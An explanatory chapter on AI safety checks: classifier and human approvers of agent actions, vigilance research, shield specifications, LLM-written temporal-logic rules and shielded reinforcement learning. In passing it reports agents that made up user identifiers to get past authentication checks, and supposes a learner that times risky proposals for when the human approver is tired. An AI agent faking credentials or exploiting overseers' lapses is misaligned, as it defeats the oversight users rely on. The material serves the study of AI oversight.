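This classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Because it is a learned approver rather than a formal shield, it comes with no proof, and its reliability has to be measured, as a person's does.

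### What the person added to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that the tester blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

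If every command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for the person alone. The person would have had to answer every prompt to add 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's rate.

Testers blocked 13.6% of all the commands. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught 6, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier were harder for anyone to recognise.

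These counts don't show how well people would catch dangerous actions if the classifier sent them only the doubtful cases. The testers also had to handle routine prompts, and might have read more carefully if there had been fewer.

### What the experiment leaves open

The testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read a prompt, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were meant to be obvious. It's hard to say which effect is larger. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans.

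The 89% is also hard to judge because the comparison doesn't include a rate of false blocks on the same sessions. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions the company had collected. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

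In that evaluation, reducing false blocks also meant missing more dangerous actions. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block uncertain cases. On its own, this stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage reviews the actions that the first one flagged, and clears most of the harmless ones but also some dangerous ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

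Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real project sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have given their agents different work, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to how actions were approved.

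### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approved them all without reading would approve 100%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a concern about danger. Still, they show that people read and judge a request when it is in plain language and comes at a point where their answer matters. This makes it more reasonable for Anthropic to recommend, despite its own results, that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

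Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that some users accept this risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, so such behaviour should not be read as confidence in the agent.

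### What the approver gets to see

Experiments with other kinds of tasks have found higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

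The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) and refused about 6% of the actions the task required. Another 44 people had help from a model that handled eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. They approved 142 of 308 overreaching actions (46.1%). This second group was no stricter despite seeing fewer prompts, although the first group's 18 prompts in about ten minutes were hardly enough to tire anyone.

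Another 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling did not indicate how much they blocked.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Of the people who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. About 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which looks more like a mistake.

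Sometimes the request doesn't contain the information the approver needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full records into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

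This example comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave each group of 20 a different display:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
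| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

Giving people more information cut the misses by more than half, but they took twice as long to decide and refused somewhat more safe requests. The difference between the log and the summary may be due to chance. Even with the best display, volunteers with no other tasks approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

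### Rare dangers and tired approvers

In these two studies, people who had not set rules in advance caught between 45% and 76% of the actions they should have stopped, depending on the group. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. One possible reason is that dangerous requests were common in the smaller studies, making up between 39% and 70% of each group's requests, while Anthropic's testers saw only one per session. The studies differ in too many other ways to show whether rarity explains the gap, but psychologists have tested its effect directly.

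In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), 21 students watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. Normally a dot turned away before it reached the object. If it didn't, the student had to press a button within about 0.4 seconds to prevent a collision. Each student did the task for about half an hour with 50% of the relevant dots failing to turn, and for another half hour with only 6% failing.

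When failures were frequent, the students missed 29% of them in the first two minutes and improved to missing about 17%. When failures were rare, they missed 40% at first and as many as 76% by the end. The last figure is rough because each two-minute block contained only two failures per student. The trend over the whole half-hour is more reliable, and tiredness alone can't explain the decline, since the same students improved when failures were frequent.

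An approver usually has more than 0.4 seconds, and detection falls less over time when the danger is easy to see. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite an experiment in which 20% of the items were targets. Over ten minutes, detection fell from 97% to 93% for targets that stood out and from 95% to 83% for faint ones.

As a learned policy gets safer, it proposes dangerous actions less often, and the rarity effect makes a human approver more likely to miss each one. The total number of misses can still fall, but by less than the improvement in the policy would suggest.

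The number of requests an approver gets also matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer, because each request uses up some of the person's attention. To illustrate with Anthropic's figures, suppose a day's work includes ten dangerous actions, and the approver catches 17% of those in the first 50 requests and 5% of those after that. If a filter sends 20 requests, including eight of the ten dangerous actions, the approver stops 1.4 of them on average. If another filter sends 200 requests, including all ten, spread evenly, the approver stops only 0.8 on average. Whether real approvers tire at this rate is uncertain, for the reasons given above.

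### Reliance on automation

People also check less when a machine seems to be doing the checking for them. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

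After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its misses, even though that reliability was low for some of them. When participants had no other task, they noticed the misses very efficiently, whichever system they had. This suggests that an approver who is also writing code or flying a second drone is at particular risk of overlooking misses.

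This can also happen to an approver with only one task. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. On both the simplest and the most complex task, more people noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. On a task of intermediate complexity, people did equally well in both periods. Anthropic's testers faced something close to a single failure in a long session, and their catch rate also fell with time.

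### Taking over from an automated car

A supervised machine keeps going while the person reacts. Research on automated cars gives the best idea of how long that reaction takes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from a warning or critical event to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button to take control. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it better reflects how long people take when nothing is urgent.

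At 20 m/s, a car travels 54 metres in 2.72 seconds, and the 40 metres of braking from the earlier example bring the total to 94 metres. Drivers who were holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer, which adds 27 metres. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster, so practised test subjects may react faster than ordinary drivers who haven't had to intervene for months.

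Only five of the studies used real cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They also warn against designing for the average, because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. A car that allows everyone 2.72 seconds would leave slower drivers too little time.

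A driver can also look straight at a danger and do nothing. In three test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automated driving for 30 minutes before the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a bag. Of the 76 drivers who had received reminders or instructions about their duty to supervise, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* attributes this to the drivers' expectations: they saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act.

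An approver makes a similar mistake when they read a dangerous command and assume the agent has a good reason for it. Checking that the approver has the window open, or delaying when the "approve" button works, doesn't correct that assumption.

### What guarantee a human approver can support

The most that an engineer can do for a human approver is to put a statistical limit on the miss rate. Suppose the person's true miss rate is p, and that each dangerous request is an independent test. The probability that the person catches all of n dangerous requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value for which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

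(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. An approver who catches 100 dangerous requests out of 100 has therefore shown a miss rate of at most about 3%. (The limit of 3.6% given earlier for 100 flights without a gust comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

To show a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000, an approver would need to catch 30,000 dangerous requests without a miss. Harmless requests don't count towards this total. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of dangerous requests, so the test would then need about 47,000 of them.

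Collecting 30,000 dangerous cases is difficult. Anthropic's experiment produced one per tester, so it would have to be 28 times as large. Putting more dangerous requests into each session would require fewer testers, but people notice dangers more easily when they are common. Using real cases avoids this problem, but if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting 30,000 cases would take 30 million requests, and someone else would have to find the dangerous ones that the approver let through. Anthropic's collection of real dangerous actions contained 52. Even if an approver had caught all of them, that would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 6%.

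The measured miss rates are far above zero. For Anthropic's testers, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 84% to 88%. If an agent proposed ten dangerous actions a day, approvers like these would let through between eight and nine of them on average. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, they would let one through about every three years.

The limit also holds only if later cases resemble the test cases. If ten operators supply all 30,000 cases, the results are weak evidence about an eleventh, because each person tends to repeat the same kinds of mistakes. A limit measured on operators who handle 20 requests a day doesn't apply to the same operators when they handle 200. A shield's proof still holds after the policy is updated, but the limit for human approvers may not, because a person who is good at spotting the old policy's mistakes may miss the new one's.

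## What specifications leave out and what people misjudge

A shield's proof holds for any policy, but only relative to a specification and an environment model that people wrote. A difference between these and what their authors wanted, or what the world does, is a specification gap. There are at least four kinds, and a mine pump can illustrate them all. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield for such a pump from two rules:

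- G(highwater → X pump): when the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- G(methane → X ¬pump): when there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because running it could cause an explosion.

The model of the mine assumes that two steps of pumping in a row lower the water, and that high water and methane never occur together. When neither is present, the policy may choose freely, for example to pump while electricity is cheap.

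### Four specification gaps

A specification can leave out a possible harm. Suppose a mechanic has a hand in the pump when the water rises. Neither rule mentions mechanics, so the shield starts the pump, even if the policy proposes to leave it off. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. She attributes nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than programming errors.

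A formula can also mean something other than its author intended. If an engineer forgets the G in the first rule, the remaining formula, highwater → X pump, applies only to the first moment of the run. The pump could then stay off through every later flood without violating the specification. The shortened formula is still well-formed LTL, and the usual correctness proof would still hold for the shield computed from it.

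The environment model can omit something that happens in practice. In a real mine, methane can seep in while the water is high, and the two rules then require opposite actions.

Finally, a sensor label can be wrong. A shield receives labels such as "methane" or "no methane", which another program derives from sensor readings. If dust clogs the gas detector, the label stays at "no methane" while gas fills the tunnel. When the water rises, the shield switches the pump on despite the gas, which would be right if the label were correct. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but can't ensure that the vision system marks the right states.

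Sometimes the policy itself produces the wrong label. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which software agents handled simulated transactions for users. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past the authentication check. The checks stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

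### When the world leaves the model

The mine pump's shield permits an action if this formula is true:

(W ∧ E) → R

W means that the current state is in the winning region, E means that the environment's latest move fits the assumptions, and R means that the action obeys the rules. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so while E is true, the shield blocks every action that breaks a rule. When methane and high water occur together, E is false and the whole formula is true for any action, so the shield allows both "pump on" and "pump off".

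The "paradise" states in the water tank's game have the same effect. A programmer could make the mine pump's shield enforce both rules anyway, but then the shield would have no action to permit, since the pump can't be both on and off.

How long the guarantee lapses depends on the damage. If the methane disperses before anything happens, the mine is back in the winning region and the proof applies again from there, whereas a tank that has overflowed has already spilled water.

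A wrong number in the model is harder to notice than an excluded event. Georgescu and colleagues also tested shields on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield's model assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test version it used two once the supply had fallen to a certain level. If the submarine is below that level with 14 units left and needs 10 steps to surface, it has 4 units to spare according to the model, so the shield lets it dive deeper. It actually needs 20 units and already cannot surface in time. The error first becomes visible when the gauge drops by two in a single step.

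### Repairing the specification automatically

Georgescu and colleagues built a system that repairs the model, and if necessary the rules, while the policy is running. A checking program compares each event with the assumptions. When an event breaks one, the system pauses the policy and goes through these steps:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. In the mine, it gives up the assumption that methane and high water never coincide.
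2. A solver checks whether any strategy can still satisfy all the rules. In the mine, none can.
3. The solver produces a sequence of environment moves that defeats every controller, and the learning program uses it to weaken the rules until a winning strategy exists.
4. The solver computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

The specifications use GR(1), a restricted form of LTL in which every specification has the form "if these assumptions hold, then these guarantees hold". This restriction makes repeated solving feasible because worst-case solving time grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, compared with doubly exponentially for full LTL.

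In the mine, the repaired rule was G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump), so the pump has to run only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues trained the policies in a mine where the two dangers never coincided, then tested them in one where they did. A reward closer to zero is better:

| Controller | Reward in the changed mine | Kept the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no shield | −672 | 0% |
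| Learned policy, original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learned policy, shield with automatic repair | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller computed from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The original shield in this table let every action through when its rules clashed. Automatic repair restored compliance with a small loss of reward, and the policy still did much better than a fixed controller.

In Seaquest, the original shield failed in every test episode and the repaired one in none. The average score with the repaired shield was 59, compared with 76 for a policy that had the correct oxygen model from the start. Agents trained with two methods that discourage violations without blocking actions also never ran out of oxygen, but they scored only about 20 because they had learned to be extremely cautious.

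The 100% in the table measures only compliance with the repaired rules, which let the pump stay off for as long as there is methane, so a mine could flood in full compliance. Georgescu and colleagues added a requirement that high water must always clear eventually. The solver showed that no controller could meet it, since the methane might never leave, so they had to assume that two steps in a row without methane will keep recurring. Exposing this hidden assumption is useful, but the assumption has no deadline, and the methane-free steps could come after the flood.

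The method also repairs only one kind of gap. The mechanic's hand breaks no assumption, so the checking program reports nothing. A clogged detector's readings fit the model perfectly. Even a model error may show up too late, as with the submarine that was already lost when its gauge first dropped by two. Georgescu and colleagues add that repairs could become slow for large specifications, and that their method needs a world that can be divided into discrete states.

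### Ranking the rules

The repair weakened the pumping rule, but it could have weakened the methane rule instead:

G((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → X ¬pump)

This version runs the pump whenever the water is high, even in gas, so it risks an explosion, while the other repair risks a flood. The two repairs are logically symmetric and equally small, and the original formulas do not specify which risk is worse.

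An engineer can supply this information by ranking the rules. When no action satisfies all of them, the shield drops the lowest-ranked rule and tries again. If the methane rule ranks first, the pump stays off. The shield must also compute the winning region for the top rule separately, because obeying a lower rule now could otherwise make the top rule impossible to obey later.

Ranking works well when one rule is much less important than the others. In the water tank, the three-second rule only protects the valve from wear. If the pump is stronger than modelled and the tank reaches 99 litres after two seconds, a shield that ranks preventing overflow above preventing wear closes the valve a second early.

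A fixed ranking of rules is less convincing in the mine. If the methane rule always comes first, a harmless trace of gas keeps the pump off while water rises around trapped miners. The engineers could give pumping priority below a certain gas concentration, but they would have to choose that threshold, and perhaps another for how fast the water is rising. Each threshold fixes one problem but adds another formula the engineers could get wrong. Ranking also can't help with a harm that no rule covers.

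### Can people read and write the formulas?

Someone has to choose between the two repairs of the mine's specification and must understand what each formula allows. A shielded system therefore also relies on human judgement when someone approves its specification.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, became interested in how people misunderstand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody noticed, though some listeners knew the logic. The researchers then asked students and researchers to translate short statements about a panel of coloured lights, or a toy locomotive, into LTL and back into English. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later gave similar questions to people at an expert symposium and some of their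 colleagues, covering both LTL and a version for runs that end.

| Group | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when explaining formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |
| 24 people from the symposium, 2023 | 34% | 20% |

In the first study, the most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the mine's pumping rule would apply for only one moment. Half of the 2021 students, and nine of the eleven in 2022, also misunderstood "until", thinking that p U q could be true even if q never happened. Someone with this belief would think that ¬takeoff U clearance lets a drone wait on the ground forever, but the formula requires that clearance eventually comes.

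These questions tested single, short formulas. Approving a specification is harder, because the approver has to consider every behaviour it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a grid-based game of capture the flag, together with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that fitted the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan fitted it.

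On average, participants got 45% right, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They preferred the English translation to the formula and the decision tree, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so the symbols alone can't explain the poor results.

Participants also tended to make the dangerous kind of error. They usually recognised a good specification, but when one allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop once they find a plan that wins, instead of searching for one that loses. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. The specifications were also short, and Siu told MIT News that any real system would need much longer ones.

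Hurley and colleagues tried to improve on this by having people work through examples. Some of their 55 participants had to draw three winning paths before they could approve a specification, or one losing path before they could reject it. Those who drew paths got 66% right, or 67% when a program also checked that their paths fitted the specification. A control group that drew nothing got 62%, and the differences could easily be chance. Guessing would give 50%, since there were only two possible answers this time. Drawing three winning paths may not help much if the problem is that people don't look for losing ones.

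Software can generate the examples instead. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that shows what a formula means so that the person writing it can check it against what they intended. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful when turning a standard for testing automated cars into formulas. This is encouraging, but it is their own impression, not a measured improvement.

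A solver can detect rules that contradict each other, as it did in the mine. It is much less help with a rule that is too weak, because weak rules are easier to satisfy and the solver still finds a winning strategy. Siu's participants were also worst at noticing specifications that allowed too much.

People who approve specifications seem to miss mistakes, much as people who approve actions miss many of the dangerous requests they see. Specification approvers do have more time, and colleagues can check their work before the policy acts. But a mistake they miss affects more than one action, because it stays in every run until somebody finds it.

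### Specifications drafted by language models

People make the most errors when writing formulas, so a natural step is to have a language model write them. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. On the first try, the share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. Stronger models have come out since. Even these error rates, 17% to 37%, are roughly in line with those of Greenman's researchers, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

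The failures clustered in a few requirements that look simple. One allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. GPT-5 mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that automatic control is active and p that the override is available. This looks right at first glance. But when e is true, the left side is false, so the implication is true whether or not the override is available. The formula says when the system must allow the override and never when it must refuse. A second rule, G((e ∨ h) → X ¬p), would supply the missing half. Only about 5 of the 30 drafts for this requirement were correct.

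Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. About 8 of 30 drafts were correct, and many of the others covered only the speaker or only the listeners. Across all the requirements, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 errors that could make a formula true even when the requirement was violated. A shield computed from such a formula would let the violation through every time.

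Asking for several drafts helps up to a point. With five tries, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but somebody then has to recognise the correct one, and people did this badly in the reading experiments. A program could compare the drafts and flag any disagreement, which would catch occasional slips but not the override error, because most drafts from most models got that requirement wrong.

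*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on requirements from two aerospace systems. In one requirement, the model treated "unless" as a simple "not" and left out the required "until" operator. Dantas and colleagues conclude from 38 studies that models usually produce well-formed formulas, but that many have the wrong meaning. For planning problems written in a different formal language, 96% of GPT-4o's output was well formed, but only 25% was correct. A syntax check is therefore weak evidence that a draft is safe to use.

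A draft specification can also be correct but awkward to review. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) compares two specifications for the same software tool, one written by a person and one by a language model. Both were correct, but the model's was much longer and repeated checks already in other tools' specifications.

Showing the model the program that its specification will check creates a further risk. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests this by giving the model a requirement and faulty code without warning it about the fault. If the resulting specification describes the code's behaviour instead of the required behaviour, the faulty code passes. Drafting a shield's specification from recordings of a policy's behaviour probably carries the same risk, because the policy's faulty behaviour could end up in the rules.

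### What a person can add

The best argument for keeping a human approver is that a person can refuse to start a pump while a mechanic's hand is in it, even if nobody listed that danger in the specification. Repairing the specification cannot replace this ability, because every repair starts from existing rules or labels.

The approver's standard is unwritten, though, and differs from person to person. In Yan's experiment with simulated assistants, 35% of the people who reviewed every action let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, so two of them picked at random would disagree about the deletion about 46% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65). They would disagree 33% of the time about a public announcement that the user was travelling, which 21% allowed. Some of this disagreement may come from inattention rather than different values, but either way the system's behaviour depends on who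 is on duty.

No one can fully check in advance how a supervisor will decide. Before the mine opens, an engineer can use a solver to check whether the shield will ever run the pump when methane is present, in every situation the model covers. A supervisor can answer the same question sincerely and still decide differently at three in the morning. Testing the supervisor on sample cases gives only a statistical estimate of their decisions.

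It is also hard to measure how often people catch harms that nobody foresaw. To count misses, researchers have to decide beforehand which requests are dangerous, so their catch rates apply to dangers that somebody had already thought of. An unforeseen harm may be easier to notice if it is shocking, like the mechanic's hand, and harder if nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

The experiments on known dangers still give some idea of when people can catch a danger that the specification omits. With the best display, volunteers approved less than half as many of the software agents' unsafe requests as they did with only a short description. A supervisor who sees only "Start pump?" has even less information. A supervisor who trusts the shield may also notice a danger but expect the shield to handle it, just as the test-track drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to handle it.

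The person's source of information matters as much as their attention. A supervisor who can see or hear the mechanic can prevent the injury. One who smells gas may notice that the detector is wrong, although methane has no smell, so this depends on other gases being present. A supervisor in a control room who sees only the detector's reading has the same wrong label as the shield and will probably approve the same action.

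## What blocking actions does to learning

A check changes the experience a policy learns from, so it affects what the policy learns, how quickly it learns, and whether it can later work without the check.

### Why learning still converges under a fixed shield

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known of these algorithms, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) after each step a little closer to

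r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and makes its corrections gradually smaller.

The proof requires that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A post-shield seems to break this rule, because the action the agent picks isn't always the one that takes effect. Alshiekh and colleagues solve this by treating the shield and the environment together as a new decision process with the transition probabilities

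P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, shield(s, a)),

where shield(s, a) is the action that the shield lets through. In the water tank at 95 litres, with the valve closed for a long time, the shield turns "open" into "close". From the learner's side, this is just a tank whose "open" button does nothing at that level. With a pre-shield, the button is missing. Either way, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on those also converges with the shield. An algorithm without such a guarantee, which includes most that use neural networks, doesn't gain one.

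The learner converges to the best policy that the shield allows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the shield stops every unsafe action and restricts the policy no more than necessary, the learner does as well in the long run as one that optimises directly under the same hard safety constraints. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, agents with a valid shield had no safety violations and matched or beat the baselines.

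The comparison is with the best safe policy, though, not the best policy overall. If the fastest route carries a small risk, a shield that allows no risk will always reduce the achievable reward. Real shields also tend to block more than necessary because their models are coarse, and training cannot recover the good policies they rule out.

### What breaks the argument

The new decision process has to include the shield's state. At 50 litres, "close" works if the valve has been open for three seconds, but does nothing if it opened one second ago. A learner that receives only the water level can't distinguish these cases, so the same action seems to have different effects in the same state. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the learner to receive the shield's state too. This is unnecessary if the learner can infer that state from its observations, as with a shield that needs only the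 drone's current cell.

The shield must also stay the same. It may choose replacements at random, but the probabilities can't change over time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states this condition, but also describes shields that tighten their risk threshold when the agent approaches danger and relax it as the agent improves. Such a shield may well be useful, but the convergence argument doesn't cover it while the threshold is changing. If the threshold eventually stops changing, the argument applies from that point on.

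A human approver can be inconsistent without breaking the argument. If a person blocks a certain move 30% of the time, the learner can treat those blocks as it treats gusts of wind. The problem is a person whose decisions drift. Suppose a person's block rate falls from 17% to 5% during a session, as the rate among Anthropic's testers did, and that a risky action earns 10 points if it goes through and costs 20 if the person blocks it. Its expected value is

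0.83 · 10 − 0.17 · 20 = 4.9

at first, and 0.95 · 10 − 0.05 · 20 = 8.5 later. If a harmless alternative earns 6 points, the learner first learns to avoid the risky action and then learns to prefer it.

If the learner could observe how long the approver had been on duty, the argument would hold again in principle, because the state would then include tiredness. But the best policy would then make its risky proposals at the end of the shift, when the approver is most tired.

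### Credit for a replaced action

When a check replaces an action, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four options: credit the proposed action with the reward, credit the proposed action with the reward minus a penalty, credit the executed action with the reward, or make both of the last two updates.

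Suppose a drone at a junction can propose "east" or "west". East is unsafe, so a post-shield always replaces it with west. The drone loses 1 point per step, and the route west takes six steps, for a total of −6. All values start at 0, the penalty is 2 points, and there is no discounting.

| Update | Learned value of "east" | Learned value of "west" | What the policy proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposal | −6 | −6 | Either |
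| Credit the proposal, with a penalty | −8 | −6 | West |
| Credit the executed action | 0 | −6 | East |
| Penalise the proposal and credit the executed action | −8 | −6 | West |

If the algorithm credits the proposed action, the two actions look equally good. That is accurate while the shield is in place, but if someone removes it, the drone flies into danger on perhaps half its visits.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action, which gives "west" the right value. But the drone never flies east, so the value of "east" stays at 0. All the real outcomes here are negative, so 0 is the highest value and the policy proposes east every time. If reaching the target earned 10 points, "west" would be worth 4 and the policy would propose it. The result depends on an arbitrary starting value or, in a neural network, on whatever the network outputs for an untried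 action.

This can also reduce reward while the shield is in place. Suppose the drone reaches the junction after one step, and another route avoids the junction and takes five steps. The route through the junction loses 7 points. Q-learning uses the highest value at the junction, which is the 0 for "east", so it estimates a loss of 1 and keeps choosing the longer route. Taking the maximum only over safe actions, as Krasowski and colleagues describe for pre-shields, changes the estimate to −1 − 6 = −7, and the drone takes the five-step route.

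Whether to credit the executed action or the proposed one also depends on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that their policy didn't choose. On-policy algorithms are designed to learn from actions sampled from the current policy, so an action inserted by the shield can distort their updates. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect crediting the executed action to work better for off-policy algorithms and crediting the proposed one to work better for on-policy algorithms.

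A pre-shield removes actions before the policy chooses, so the proposed and executed actions are the same. If a policy gives east a probability of 0.7, west 0.2 and north 0.1, and the shield removes east, the probabilities rise to about 0.67 for west and 0.33 for north. But the policy learns nothing about east, because the result of flying east never appears in its training data. It may go back to preferring east as soon as the shield is removed.

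Of these signals, only a penalty teaches the policy to stop proposing the unsafe action, and it doesn't always work. The Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues, for example, kept returning to the forbidden area despite the penalty. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### How the replacement affects exploration

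The choice of replacement action determines which safe actions the agent tries. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a fixed fallback action makes the agent experience that action far more often than others. A shield that picks the safe action nearest to the proposal concentrates experience at the edge of the safe set. If the safe steering angles run from −10° to 10° and the policy proposes anything between 10° and 30°, the car always steers at exactly 10°. Choosing a safe action at random spreads experience evenly but makes less use of what the policy has already learned.

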